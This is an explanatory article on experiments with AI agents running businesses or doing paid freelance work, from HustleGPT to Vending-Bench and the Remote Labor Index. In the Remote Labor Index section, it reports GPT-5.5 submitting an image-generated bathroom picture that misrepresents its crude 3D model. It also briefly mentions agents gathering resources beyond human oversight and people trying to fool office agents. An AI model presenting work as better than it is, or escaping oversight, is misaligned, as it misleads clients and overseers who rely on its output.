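# Experiments with AI agents running revenue-earning businesses, from HustleGPT to Project Vend

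## What does it mean for an AI agent to run a business, and why test it?

Since 2023, researchers, companies and journalists have experimented with giving language models money and instructing them to make more. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should follow the text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude are examples. In the earliest experiments, a person carried out whatever the model suggested. In later ones, the model sends its own emails, sets its own prices and, in a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, directs human staff. Many of the best-documented attempts come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup co-founded by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson. Several involve Anthropic, which makes Claude.

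To "run" a business here means to make its routine decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, which supplier to use, and when to reorder. Legal responsibility stays with people. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and formally employs the first two workers the agent hired, as Observer reported.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that can act on the text and report back. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 Anthropic guide for software developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and picks its own tools. It uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the steps beforehand. For example, a program that counts the cans in stock every Monday and has a model write the order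 email is a workflow, but it would be an agent if the model decided whether to count the cans.

An AI agent works in a loop. The software sends the model text containing its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to act or get information, such as web search or a checkout system. The model replies. If the reply contains a tool call, such as setting the price of cola to $2.50, and the call is in the right format, the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the agent reaches a limit or a person stops it. The model can't operate the checkout system directly, so a reply in the wrong format changes nothing in the shop.

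A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives at the start. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes a small office shop run by a Claude model, includes part of one. Under these instructions, the model owns a vending machine, its task is to make a profit, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. People at Andon Labs will do physical work for an hourly fee.

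A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A shop that trades for weeks produces far more text than fits. In most of the experiments in *Vending-Bench*, a paper on a simulated vending machine, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step, or over 20,000 English words. The model could not see anything older unless it retrieved it with a tool call. They therefore supplied storage outside the window: a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that returns notes similar in meaning to a query. An agent's "memory" in these experiments is mostly such notes, which help only if the model writes down the right thing and later looks it up.

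Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software, prompts, tools and procedures around the model. Whether an agent works can depend on it. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to fix software bugs, they spent more time on its tools than on its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to its current folder. These stopped once the engineers changed the tool to require the full location, with no change to the model. A business run by an agent may also fail because of a clumsy tool, so it is hard to attribute a result to the model alone. Andon Labs handles this in its simulations by giving every model the same plain scaffolding. Its founders conceded in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that this is a trade-off, since a model might perform better with a harness tuned to it.

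Running a business also requires a long sequence of small decisions. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake from which the agent never recovers, the chance of avoiding every such mistake over 2,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent and agents do recover from some of them. But it helps explain how a model that answers single questions very well might still run a shop badly. Such a model would lack what researchers call long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that the lack of this ability kept models from becoming digital co-workers. Backlund and Petersson took up his suggestion, and chose a vending machine because each separate task in running one is easy and the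 difficulty lies in keeping at it.

### Four kinds of test

The experiments differ in who acts on the model's decisions and in where the money comes from.

In the simplest arrangement, a person asks the model what to do and then does it, as in HustleGPT, a 2023 social-media challenge that used OpenAI's model GPT-4. The person places the orders, publishes the website and talks to customers. Both the person and the model contribute to any earnings, so without a comparison we can't tell what the person would have earned alone.

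In a dollar-valued benchmark, testers collect tasks with known market prices, such as programming jobs from a freelance site, and score a model by the total price of the tasks it completes. If a client once paid $500 for a repair and the model's repair passes the checks, the score rises by $500. The model isn't running a business, because no client pays it and it doesn't have to find clients or agree on fees.

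In a simulated business the model does have to find suppliers and win customers, but software simulates both. Backlund and Petersson had a second language model write the suppliers' emails, while a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product variety, the weather and the day of the week. Researchers can repeat such a test as often as they can afford to. In the successor to that simulation, each model trades for a simulated year and its headline score is the average of five complete attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. *MerchantBench*, a 2026 benchmark, extends the approach to online selling, where the agent must choose, list and price products. Petersson (2026) acknowledged in *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk with the same title as the paper, that even a careful simulation cannot perfectly reproduce how real customers behave.

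An agent can also run a real business, with real goods and real losses, while people do the physical work. Accounts of these businesses tend to overstate the agent's independence. Fortune (2026) described the premise of the machine at Anthropic's office as an AI running a business with no human input. In the first phase, however, Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without making this apparent to the agent, acted as its wholesaler. By the summer of 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent firms, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledged that its team intervened regularly. Staff also reviewed some outgoing messages and stopped at least one email before it was sent.

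### Revenue, margin, profit and net worth

Revenue is the money customers pay. Gross profit is revenue minus what the shop paid for the goods it sold, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Profit is what remains after subtracting all other costs too, including wages and rent. An AI-run shop has one unfamiliar cost, inference, which is the cost of running the model.

Net worth measures what a business holds at a given moment. The first Vending-Bench scored agents on net worth, counting cash, including coins still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Vending-Bench 2 instead uses the money balance, the cash in the account at the end of the simulated year.

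An invented example shows how far apart these figures can lie. An agent runs a snack shop in an office for one month.

| Item | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: 1,000 snacks at $3.00 | +$3,000 | $3,000 |
| Wholesale cost of those snacks at $1.80 | −$1,800 | $1,200 |
| Wages: 20 hours of restocking at $25 | −$500 | $700 |
| Rent | −$400 | $300 |
| Inference: $15 a day for 30 days | −$450 | −$150 |

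The shop has a gross margin of 40 per cent, but it loses $150 if it has to pay for its floor space, restocking and model. If the host company lends the space and a research lab pays for the restocking and the model, the shop's own books show a gain of $1,200.

The inference figure is the least certain of these. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) put the cost of Claude Fable 5.1, then among the strongest models, at $3.69 per task on a standard set of test tasks, so $15 a day would buy about four such tasks. The same article put some mid-tier models at one-sixth of the flagship cost. At that rate, the monthly bill would fall to $75 and the shop would make $225, provided the cheaper model sold as many snacks.

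Profit also depends on how many snacks the shop sells. If restocking hours grow in step with sales while rent and inference stay fixed, each snack contributes $1.20 less 50 cents of labour, or 70 cents, towards fixed costs of $850. The shop then breaks even at about 1,215 snacks a month, over a fifth more than it sells now.

Suppose the agent began with $1,000 and bought 1,200 snacks, of which 200 are still on the shelf. Before the last three costs are deducted, its money balance is $1,840 and its net worth is $2,200. Deducting them lowers these figures to $490 and $850. The $360 difference between balance and net worth is the unsold stock, which counts in full even if it never sells.

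Published results stop at different lines of this table. Andon Labs reported more than $14,000 in "total sales (not profits)" for its seven machines. Backlund and Petersson charged their simulated business $2 a day for the machine, but their scoring formula leaves out the cost of inference, even though most runs used around 25 million tokens. Petersson's chart for a café in Stockholm tracks profit before fixed costs, which is a reasonable way to see whether trade is improving but cannot show that the café covers all its costs.

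### Why researchers measure earnings

Most tests of language models produce a percentage of correct answers, and models keep reaching the top of the scale. *BYOB*, a 2026 newsletter article on benchmarks, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Leading models levelled off on it after GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023, and a harder version followed in 2024. Near the top, faults in the questions make models hard to tell apart. The Andon Labs founders told Latent Space that on many tests there is no real difference between 92 and 93 per cent, whereas a model can always make more money. This slightly overstates the case for their own simulation, where a vending machine with twelve slots and a formula for demand can sell only so much in a day. Still, the scale has no fixed end point, so better models can continue to score higher.

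Earnings also depend on many skills at once. An agent that negotiates a low wholesale price and then forgets to restock gains nothing from the bargain. Developers have trained recent models intensively on long programming tasks, and Petersson sees running a shop as one way to test whether that ability carries over to other kinds of work. But total earnings don't show which skill failed, so researchers have to read the agent's messages and tool calls to find the cause.

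Safety is another reason to test whether AI agents can run businesses. Backlund and Petersson argue that AI would need the ability to acquire capital and manage resources for many valuable uses, and also in many hypothetical scenarios where it is dangerous. Anthropic makes the same case in more practical terms: reliable AI managers could help businesses grow, but criminals could use them to finance their activities, and more autonomous systems might one day have reason to gather resources without human oversight. Publishing scores could encourage developers to train for the test, which would speed up the ability it is meant to monitor. Backlund and Petersson recognise this risk but think being unprepared would be worse. They have some stake in that judgment, since their company, Andon Labs, builds tests for AI companies and Anthropic was one of its early customers.

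Income is still a noisy measure of ability. A shop may do well because of a good location or one large order, and nobody can rerun the same shop many times to average out the luck. Publicity also distorts income. When the Stockholm café opened, newspaper coverage brought unusual demand while a Google model was in charge. An OpenAI model took over later, in quieter conditions, so comparing the café's income under each model cannot show which managed it better. Attention also affects how people treat the agents. Andon Labs reported that people at every site tried to fool its office agents several times on most days, which helps reveal weaknesses but is unlike the normal business of a vending machine.

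Subsidies can make almost any of these businesses look better than it is, as the snack shop shows. Over a short trial, an agent can even rank well on profit by doing very little. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported on a contest in which three models each started five companies and every company lost money. The model that ranked first on average profit had sold nothing, but its average loss of $89 per business was the smallest.

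## What happened when people let GPT-4 direct a business in 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer in Oklahoma City, told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI", that it had $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without doing anything illegal. Fall said he would do everything it told him to and keep it informed of the cash total. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) reprinted the full prompt, which ends with "No manual labor." Fall posted about the experiment on Twitter, called himself the model's "human liaison" and invited people to follow along.

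GPT-4 had no tools or bank account, and its only information about the business was what Fall typed back to it, so it was not working as an agent.

### From a lawnmower to a dead website

The prompt began as a joke. According to *HustleGPT* (Concha, 2023), Fall first asked GPT-4 to play a ruthless entrepreneur with no moral compass, and it refused. A milder version produced a plan to buy a used lawnmower for $50, print flyers and mow lawns. Fall wanted to stay at his computer, so he ruled out manual labour.

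GPT-4 then proposed an affiliate marketing site, which publishes articles about other companies' products and earns a commission when readers buy through its links. It left the choice of subject to Fall. He recalled on The Startup Ideas Podcast about 48 hours later that he handed the choice back, and GPT-4 picked eco-friendly products and the name Green Gadget Guru. Fall (2023) posted each step in his Twitter thread. GPT-4 described a logo for the image generator DALL-E to draw, specified the page layout, including a five-column grid, and drafted an article on ten kitchen gadgets that named real products. The site went live on the first day. GPT-4's instructions also included spending $40 on Facebook and Instagram advertising.

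By the second day strangers were sending money, and Fall gave GPT-4 a new target of $100,000 in cash. *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (Windows Central, 2023) reports that the model's plan was to hire content creators, look into dropshipping (selling goods that a supplier sends straight to the customer) and develop subscription software. CNN interviewed Fall that week. He asked GPT-4 what to say, and its answer was to use the airtime to recruit a web designer and a writer.

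Fall had promised daily updates for 30 days, but they soon slowed. When a Futurism reporter asked about the unfinished site in late March, he replied that it was an "AI directed website moving at human speed". On 12 April he announced that HustleGPT would come second to his other work, and many followers accused him of grifting (Rylah, 2023, *What happened with HustleGPT*). Days later, an interview with Fall in Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023) described a small group still working on the site part-time. He stopped posting on Twitter and Instagram in May, and later that year the site's address returned an error page.

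The site had never been ready to trade. In *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, Harrison Dupré found that its product categories, from electronics to kitchenware, all showed the same green shirt and none led to a product. She described the blog as nothing but "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, though Rylah found the first article still in place. GPT-4's plan depended on affiliate links, but Harrison Dupré found none, so nobody learned whether the plan would have earned anything.

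### The money, line by line

Early coverage counted investment as profit. Document Journal (2023) reported that the company had made over $1,000 "in profit" within a couple of days, but most of that money had come from investors.

| Item | Amount | Date in 2023 | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall's starting money | $100 | 15 March | No disagreement |
| Domain name | $8.16 | 15 March | No disagreement |
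| Hosting | $28 or $29 | 15 March | Fall gave $28 in his thread; Rylah gives $29 |
| Social media ads | $40 | 15 March | Fall's first cash total does not deduct it |
| Investors and donors | About $7,700 | By day four | Mercury gives $1,378.84 |
| Revenue | $130 | 19 March | Another report gives $109 two days later |
| Product sales and affiliate income | $0 | To mid-April | No disagreement |
| Claimed valuation | $25,000 | 16 March | Not money received |

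The amount investors contributed is the hardest figure to establish. After the first day, Fall had $163.84 in cash, which was his own $100 plus $100 from one investor, minus the cost of the domain and hosting. The next day he reported $1,378.84, including a new $500 investment, which implies that another $715 arrived in between. Mercury presents $1,378.84 as the amount raised, but it was the cash balance and included what remained of Fall's own $100. On his figures, about $1,300 had come from outside by then.

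Mercury adds that Fall "never took funding again", which conflicts with his claim two days later of about $7,700 in investment. Stone (2023), in *Who's really making money from HustleGPT?*, also put the investment at more than $7,000. Membership fees might explain part of the gap. According to Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT*, Fall opened a group on the chat service Discord on 17 March, charged $5 for entry and quickly drew over 1,000 members. If all of them paid, he collected at least $5,000, but no published account shows where he counted it. All these totals depend on Fall's word. Harrison Dupré later asked him whether the money had ever gone into the business and got no answer.

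Revenue was small by every account. A screenshot of Fall's tweet of 19 March shows $130. Landymore's *Man Starts Business With Only $100 By Doing What ChatGPT Tells Him* reported $109 for the first full week, a lower figure despite its later date. Mercury still gave $130 in mid-April, so the business seems to have taken in nothing for most of a month. Harrison Dupré doubted even the $130, since she saw neither ads nor affiliate links on the site. According to Mercury, most of it came from promoted tweets, meaning advertisers paid for space in Fall's Twitter feed. Greg Isenberg, who hosts The Startup Ideas Podcast, bought one of these ads for $65, half the reported total.

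The $25,000 valuation came from a single transaction, in which an investor paid $500 for 2 per cent of the company. Another backer paid $100 for 4 per cent of revenue, which on the same basis would value the company at $2,500. That backer's share of the last reported revenue was $5.20.

None of this charges the business for Fall's time or his GPT-4 subscription.

### Who made the decisions, and what brought in the money?

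Fall said he wanted to put the model in charge and act as its servant. The division of work was less one-sided than that.

| Matter | What GPT-4 decided or wrote | What Fall did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | Wrote the prompt, then set the $100,000 target |
| Type of business | Lawn mowing, then an affiliate site | Rejected lawn mowing |
| Website | Subject, name, layout, first article | Bought the domain and hosting, built the pages |
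| Logo | The description given to DALL-E | Redrew the result in a drawing program |
| Investors | Whether to accept, decline or bargain | Passed on the offers and held the money |
| Staff | Whom to hire and on what terms | Found candidates through his audience |
| Publicity | Approved an ad, suggested what to say on CNN | Started the thread, posted updates, gave interviews |

Fall did defer to the model on many points, sometimes against his professional judgment. He was a branding designer and thought its approach to the logo was a bad idea, but he entered its description word for word. When a web developer asked for a share of the proceeds instead of a fee, Fall had GPT-4 set the terms. It offered 1.5 per cent of revenue, with nothing due until the developer had stayed a year. The developer, who had been thinking of 2 per cent, accepted. This is slight evidence that GPT-4 could follow start-up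 customs and bargain, although on revenue of $130 the share would be worth less than $2.

But Fall decided what to ask and which answers to rule out. He told Concha he worded his prompts to give the model "the illusion of free rein". Landymore pointed out that a brand designer already knows which questions to ask. Fall thought the best results came from people going back and forth with the AI, somewhere between using it as a tool and obeying it.

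Fall's publicity explains the income better than GPT-4's direction does, which is the larger problem for the claim that GPT-4 ran a business. He had fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers before the experiment and more than 96,000 by 19 March. Twitter counted about 20 million views of the first post. Investors put in money while the site had nothing to sell, and most of the revenue came from tweets. In a 16 March reply that Know Your Meme preserves, one critic told Fall that the thread was not HustleGPT's idea and was apparently his main source of income.

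Isenberg, for example, paid $65 for an ad promoting his own online community. He had known Fall since about 2014 and noticed how fast the post was spreading, so he sent the money within moments of GPT-4's approval. The ad drew 2,400 likes, and thousands of people joined the community. He had bought access to Fall's audience at a very low price, and Green Gadget Guru's articles had nothing to do with it.

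The attention came from a thread that Fall chose to write about an idea that was new that week, and a second person using the same prompt could not count on it. Turning attention into money is part of business, though, and GPT-4 approved the ad and negotiated with investors. The Decoder's *HustleGPT* (2023) called the project "more of an advertising success than an entrepreneurial one", which fits the figures. To separate the effect of GPT-4's decisions from that of Fall's audience, somebody would have had to run the same prompt privately, or give a person with the same audience $100 and no model.

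The publicity also spoiled the test Fall had wanted to watch, because it brought in investors' money before the cash ran low. He told Isenberg that he had hoped to see the model spend down to its last $10 and get "really scrappy", and that he had been ready to go round garage sales.

A few weeks later, in a similar experiment, an Australian digital artist who goes by Rhett Mankind put up $69 and asked GPT-4 to help him create a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose appeal is mainly a joke or a story. By 10 May the coin, Turbo, had a market capitalisation of about $77 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million*. GPT-4 contributed more to Turbo than to Fall's site. Mankind could not program, and the model wrote the code over several days while he and his Twitter followers worked through the errors.

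The first launch still failed. Mankind had paid another $500 to put the coin on the market, and a bot bought nearly all of it. His followers voted for him to continue, GPT-4 suggested crowdfunding, and the second launch succeeded. The $77 million is the market price multiplied by all 69 billion coins and, like Fall's $25,000, is not money anyone received. Mankind did make enough to afford a house by selling some of his coins. But one buyer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the story behind Turbo had caught his eye. A meme coin offers buyers little besides its story, so its price is close to a direct measure of publicity.

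### The other hustlers

Fall's prompt was easy to copy, and many people did. A software developer known as jtmuller5 started a public register of their ventures on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, a blog post he published under the name AI Co-Founded, describes the register growing from 30 entries to almost 90. Stone found around 190 on 28 March, and the last version, *The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023), lists 202. Chat groups were much larger, though joining one did not mean starting a business. Rylah counted about 5,200 members in one Discord group and 3,500 in Makeshift, a separate group that Fall had founded.

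Most entries were businesses that were cheap to start and could be run from a computer, including affiliate sites, T-shirts, colouring books, pet supplies, recipe apps and games. Several of the ventures that earned money sold to other AI enthusiasts. Their products included a guide to GPT-4, a set of spreadsheet templates that call the model, and advertising on a web page for other HustleGPT ventures. The same craze probably helped their sales. The register also lists EntrepreneurGPT, described only as "Autonomous GPT-4", an early sign of the later trials in which agents acted without a human liaison.

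People overruled the model in these ventures too. GPT-4 first advised jtmuller5 to sell basketballs and jerseys during the American college tournament. He didn't want to, and offered it his own ideas, which led to ChatCode Tutor, a set of ready-made questions for people learning to program with a chatbot. GPT-4 supplied the name, the slogan and much of the content. When he wrote his blog post, he had low traffic and no sales, but the register later listed the venture as having earned at least a dollar.

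The best-documented sale is of Savage Cards, a website that generated rude greeting cards. Its owner, Hazel Lim, described the project in *How I Built a Startup with a $1 Budget Using ChatGPT4* (2023), published in her newsletter, Tiny Empires. She set out to build a start-up with $1 and sell it for $500 within two weeks. GPT-4 helped her choose the idea and wrote the code that passed a customer's request to a language model and turned the reply into a card. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had failed at this. Lim copied the code into place, set up the database and email system, and built the part customers saw. Fixing errors took more time than any other task.

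After two weeks the site had generated more than 480 cards and collected about 80 email addresses. Tiny Empires reported in the second part of the story that Lim put the site up for sale at an event for software built with little or no programming, received five offers and accepted one that beat her target by 20 per cent, or about $600. Unlike Green Gadget Guru, the project achieved a real sale at a stated price, though the account is the seller's own. The buyer paid for the website, not for cards, so the sale does not show that the cards could make a profit. The $1 budget leaves out Lim's two weeks of work and her $20-a-month subscription to GPT-4. She had just finished a course in building this kind of software, and her tweets about the project had been seen about 130,000 times.

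Lim also reported that ChatGPT's chat history went offline for a time, so anyone who had kept their business plan only in the chat lost access to it. She estimated that half of the participants could not retrieve their work.

The register cannot show how often such ventures succeeded. It lists 27 of its 202 entries (13 per cent) as "money makers", but a screenshot of a single sale or donation of $1 was enough to qualify. It does not record total earnings or costs. People added themselves, so those who tried the prompt and soon gave up are missing.

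Reporting was also lopsided, because owners who proved they had earned a first dollar got a green square and a place in a public vote, while those who quit had no reason to tell anyone. Only two ventures are marked "discontinued", and 173 are listed as still building. jtmuller5 moved the list to another website on 28 March, less than two weeks after Fall's first post. Many of the 173 may have been abandoned by then, and others may have earned money later. Green Gadget Guru is one of the 27 ventures listed as having earned money.

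## Can agents complete work that clients have paid for?

People did so much of the work and publicity for the HustleGPT ventures that the sales are little evidence of what a model can do for a paying customer. Finished jobs from freelance marketplaces are more useful to researchers because each comes with a written request, a price and work that satisfied the client. Researchers can give an agent the same request and compare the results.

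Two benchmarks test agents on work that clients have paid for, with each job valued in dollars. OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, which consists of software jobs, in February 2025. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of design, video, audio, architecture and similar projects. In 2026 the best model passed about four-fifths of SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for about one project in six. As in any dollar-valued benchmark, the agents did not have to find clients and received no money.

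### SWE-Lancer's million dollars

SWE-Lancer contains over 1,400 jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, the maximum score of $1 million is the total the jobs actually paid. Prices run from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for building a new feature, but they may come from a narrow market. All 463 tasks in the version described in Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, part of a UK government collection of AI tests, come from postings for the open-source code of Expensify, a company that makes software for expense claims.

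In a coding task, the model receives the program and a description of what is wrong or missing, and must change the code. In a managerial task, it reads several proposals for solving a problem and picks one. It passes if it picks the one that the engineering manager originally chose. The Decoder describes a managerial task about inserting images in an iPhone app, where the proposals differed in the clipboard formats they could handle and in how often they would ask the user for permission.

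End-to-end tests grade the coding tasks by operating the finished program as a user would. These tests are harder to pass than a test of a single function. One $1,000 job was to fix a user's profile picture that looked different on different pages. Its test logged in, uploaded pictures and checked how they appeared across accounts. Experienced engineers triple-checked the tests because a faulty one could fail a good repair.

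Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first round, passing 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks and 44.9 per cent of the managerial ones, according to The Decoder. It completed tasks worth $208,050 out of $500,800 on SWE-Lancer Diamond, the public portion of the benchmark, and over $400,000 on the full set. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o came second and third, Discover Magazine reported. The models could often find the faulty part of a program but then fixed the symptom rather than the cause.

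Most of Claude's dollars probably came from the managerial tasks. Its share of the money on Diamond was 41.5 per cent, much closer to its pass rate for choosing proposals than to its pass rate for writing code. Choosing is easier to get right by luck, because a random guess among four proposals would match the manager's choice a quarter of the time. Somebody also still has to write the code after a correct choice.

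OpenAI revised the benchmark in July 2025 so that the tasks no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a main cause of scores varying between attempts. The later results below cover only the coding tasks in Diamond and come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

| Date | Model | Score on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% |
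| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $34,000 |
| August 2025 | o3 | $86,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $112,000 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% |

GPT-5's $112,000 isn't directly comparable with Claude's $208,050, which includes the managerial tasks. The units changed and the tasks were revised, so the results don't give an exact trend, but models improved a great deal. GPT-5's dollar score was more than three times GPT-4.1's in the same set of results, and the best pass rate rose from about a quarter to about four-fifths in a year.

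Some of that rise may come from models having seen the answers, since Expensify's code and SWE-Lancer's Diamond tasks are both public. In early 2026 OpenAI stopped using another public coding benchmark, and explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had ended up in models' training data.

Newer tests are also harder. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The requests were chosen for their difficulty, and 76 were kept private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3 per cent, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. That unreliability would matter to a client who pays for one attempt.

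### What dollar weighting adds and hides

Scoring agents by the dollars they earn can separate two that have the same pass rate. For example, a hypothetical test might have ten jobs priced within SWE-Lancer's range: eight bug fixes at $50 each, one repair at $1,000 and one feature at $32,000, for a total of $33,400.

| Agent | Jobs passed | Pass rate | Dollars | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
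| A | Eight bug fixes | 80% | $400 | 1.2% |
| B | Seven bug fixes and the feature | 80% | $32,350 | 96.9% |
| C | The feature only | 10% | $32,000 | 95.8% |

Agents A and B pass the same number of jobs, but B scores 80 times as many dollars. The dollar difference is useful because it reflects how much more the client valued the feature than any bug fix, and presumably how much more work it took.

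But the dollar score almost entirely reflects one job. Agent C scores nearly as much as B even though it fails every routine repair, so a company with a backlog of small bugs would choose badly if it relied on the dollar score. That score also depends more on luck. If B completes the feature in only half of its attempts, its score will be sometimes $32,350 and sometimes $350, while its pass rate moves only between 80 and 70 per cent. A reader needs both the dollar score and the pass rate, ideally from several attempts.

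### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to cover a wider range of remote work than most tests of agents, which concentrate on software and writing. They recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work, paying an average of $41 per sample. They also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use others they had found online. After checking and cleaning the projects, they kept 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. These include five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, a browser game in which players merge falling objects, and floor plans and bathroom designs based on a scanned drawing and photographs.

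Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and a professional's finished version. The professionals reported their own hours and prices. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large jobs raise the average to 28.9 hours and $633. The largest reached 450 hours and $22,500. The prices total $143,991. Most are what clients paid, but some are the professional's estimate of a fair price for doing the work again.

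Three trained evaluators judged each project, because no automatic test can decide whether an animation is good enough. They compared the agent's files with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent's version could have small flaws and still pass if the professional's had similar ones. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass.

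The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly everything failed, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two evaluators who each passed one project in forty at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They re-examined all the work that the evaluators had passed. They also judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected.

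The first results were very low. In the table below, the number of projects follows from the published rates.

| Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5, using typed commands | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| GPT-5, using screen and mouse | 2 | 0.8% | $858 |
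| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

Dollar weighting changes how the agents compare here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both passed five projects, but Claude's were worth about 50 per cent more. GPT-5 with typed commands passed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned more. With so few passes, a single project can change the ranking, so neither column is good evidence of which agent was better. Manus passed 2.5 per cent of the projects but collected only 1.2 per cent of the money, so it mostly succeeded on lower-paying ones.

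Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 per cent. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In some sets of renderings, a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did better at producing sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and interactive charts, and at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

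By mid-2026 the top rate had risen more than sixfold. It rose slowly at first, from 2.5 per cent for the original version of Manus to 4.17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic's Fable 5 then reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3 per cent. The Decoder gave a slightly earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.

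The agents' working conditions improved along with the models. In the first round, no agent spent more than $30 on a project, and the agents that worked through a screen and mouse had an hour by default. In the 2026 round, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The comparison therefore shows how much the best available agents have improved, but it can't show how much of the gain came from better models.

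### Why software scores are so much higher

GPT-5.2 passed 74.6 per cent of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. The difference in settings can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

A third benchmark, GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers well-specified office tasks in 44 occupations, such as making presentations and spreadsheets. Human judges compare the models' results with professionals' work, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. This counts against explaining the earlier results by saying that models are good only at code, or that human judges are harsher than automatic tests.

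The kind of product seems to matter more. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, all in text. An agent making an animation or a building plan has to look at the result, notice what a client would dislike and correct it in specialised software. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check their work in this way, especially in architecture, games and websites. Agents did well on interactive charts, which are also visual but can be made by writing code alone.

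In the 2026 round, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A judge could see this only by opening the 3D file.

The standard for passing also differs. SWE-Lancer's tests check specified behaviour, so code that behaves correctly passes even if another programmer would find it ugly. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for their projects and found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Fable 5's engagement ring design, for example, was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but its rounded prongs looked careless next to the jeweller's version, and it would not have passed as finished work.

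The choice of projects also lowers the score. The researchers left out content writing and related categories because models could already do much of that work, so they would have learned little from testing it. They also left out several kinds of software work, including mobile apps and desktop programs. An automation rate of 15.8 per cent therefore excludes some of the easiest jobs for AI and shouldn't be read as the share of all remote work that agents can do.

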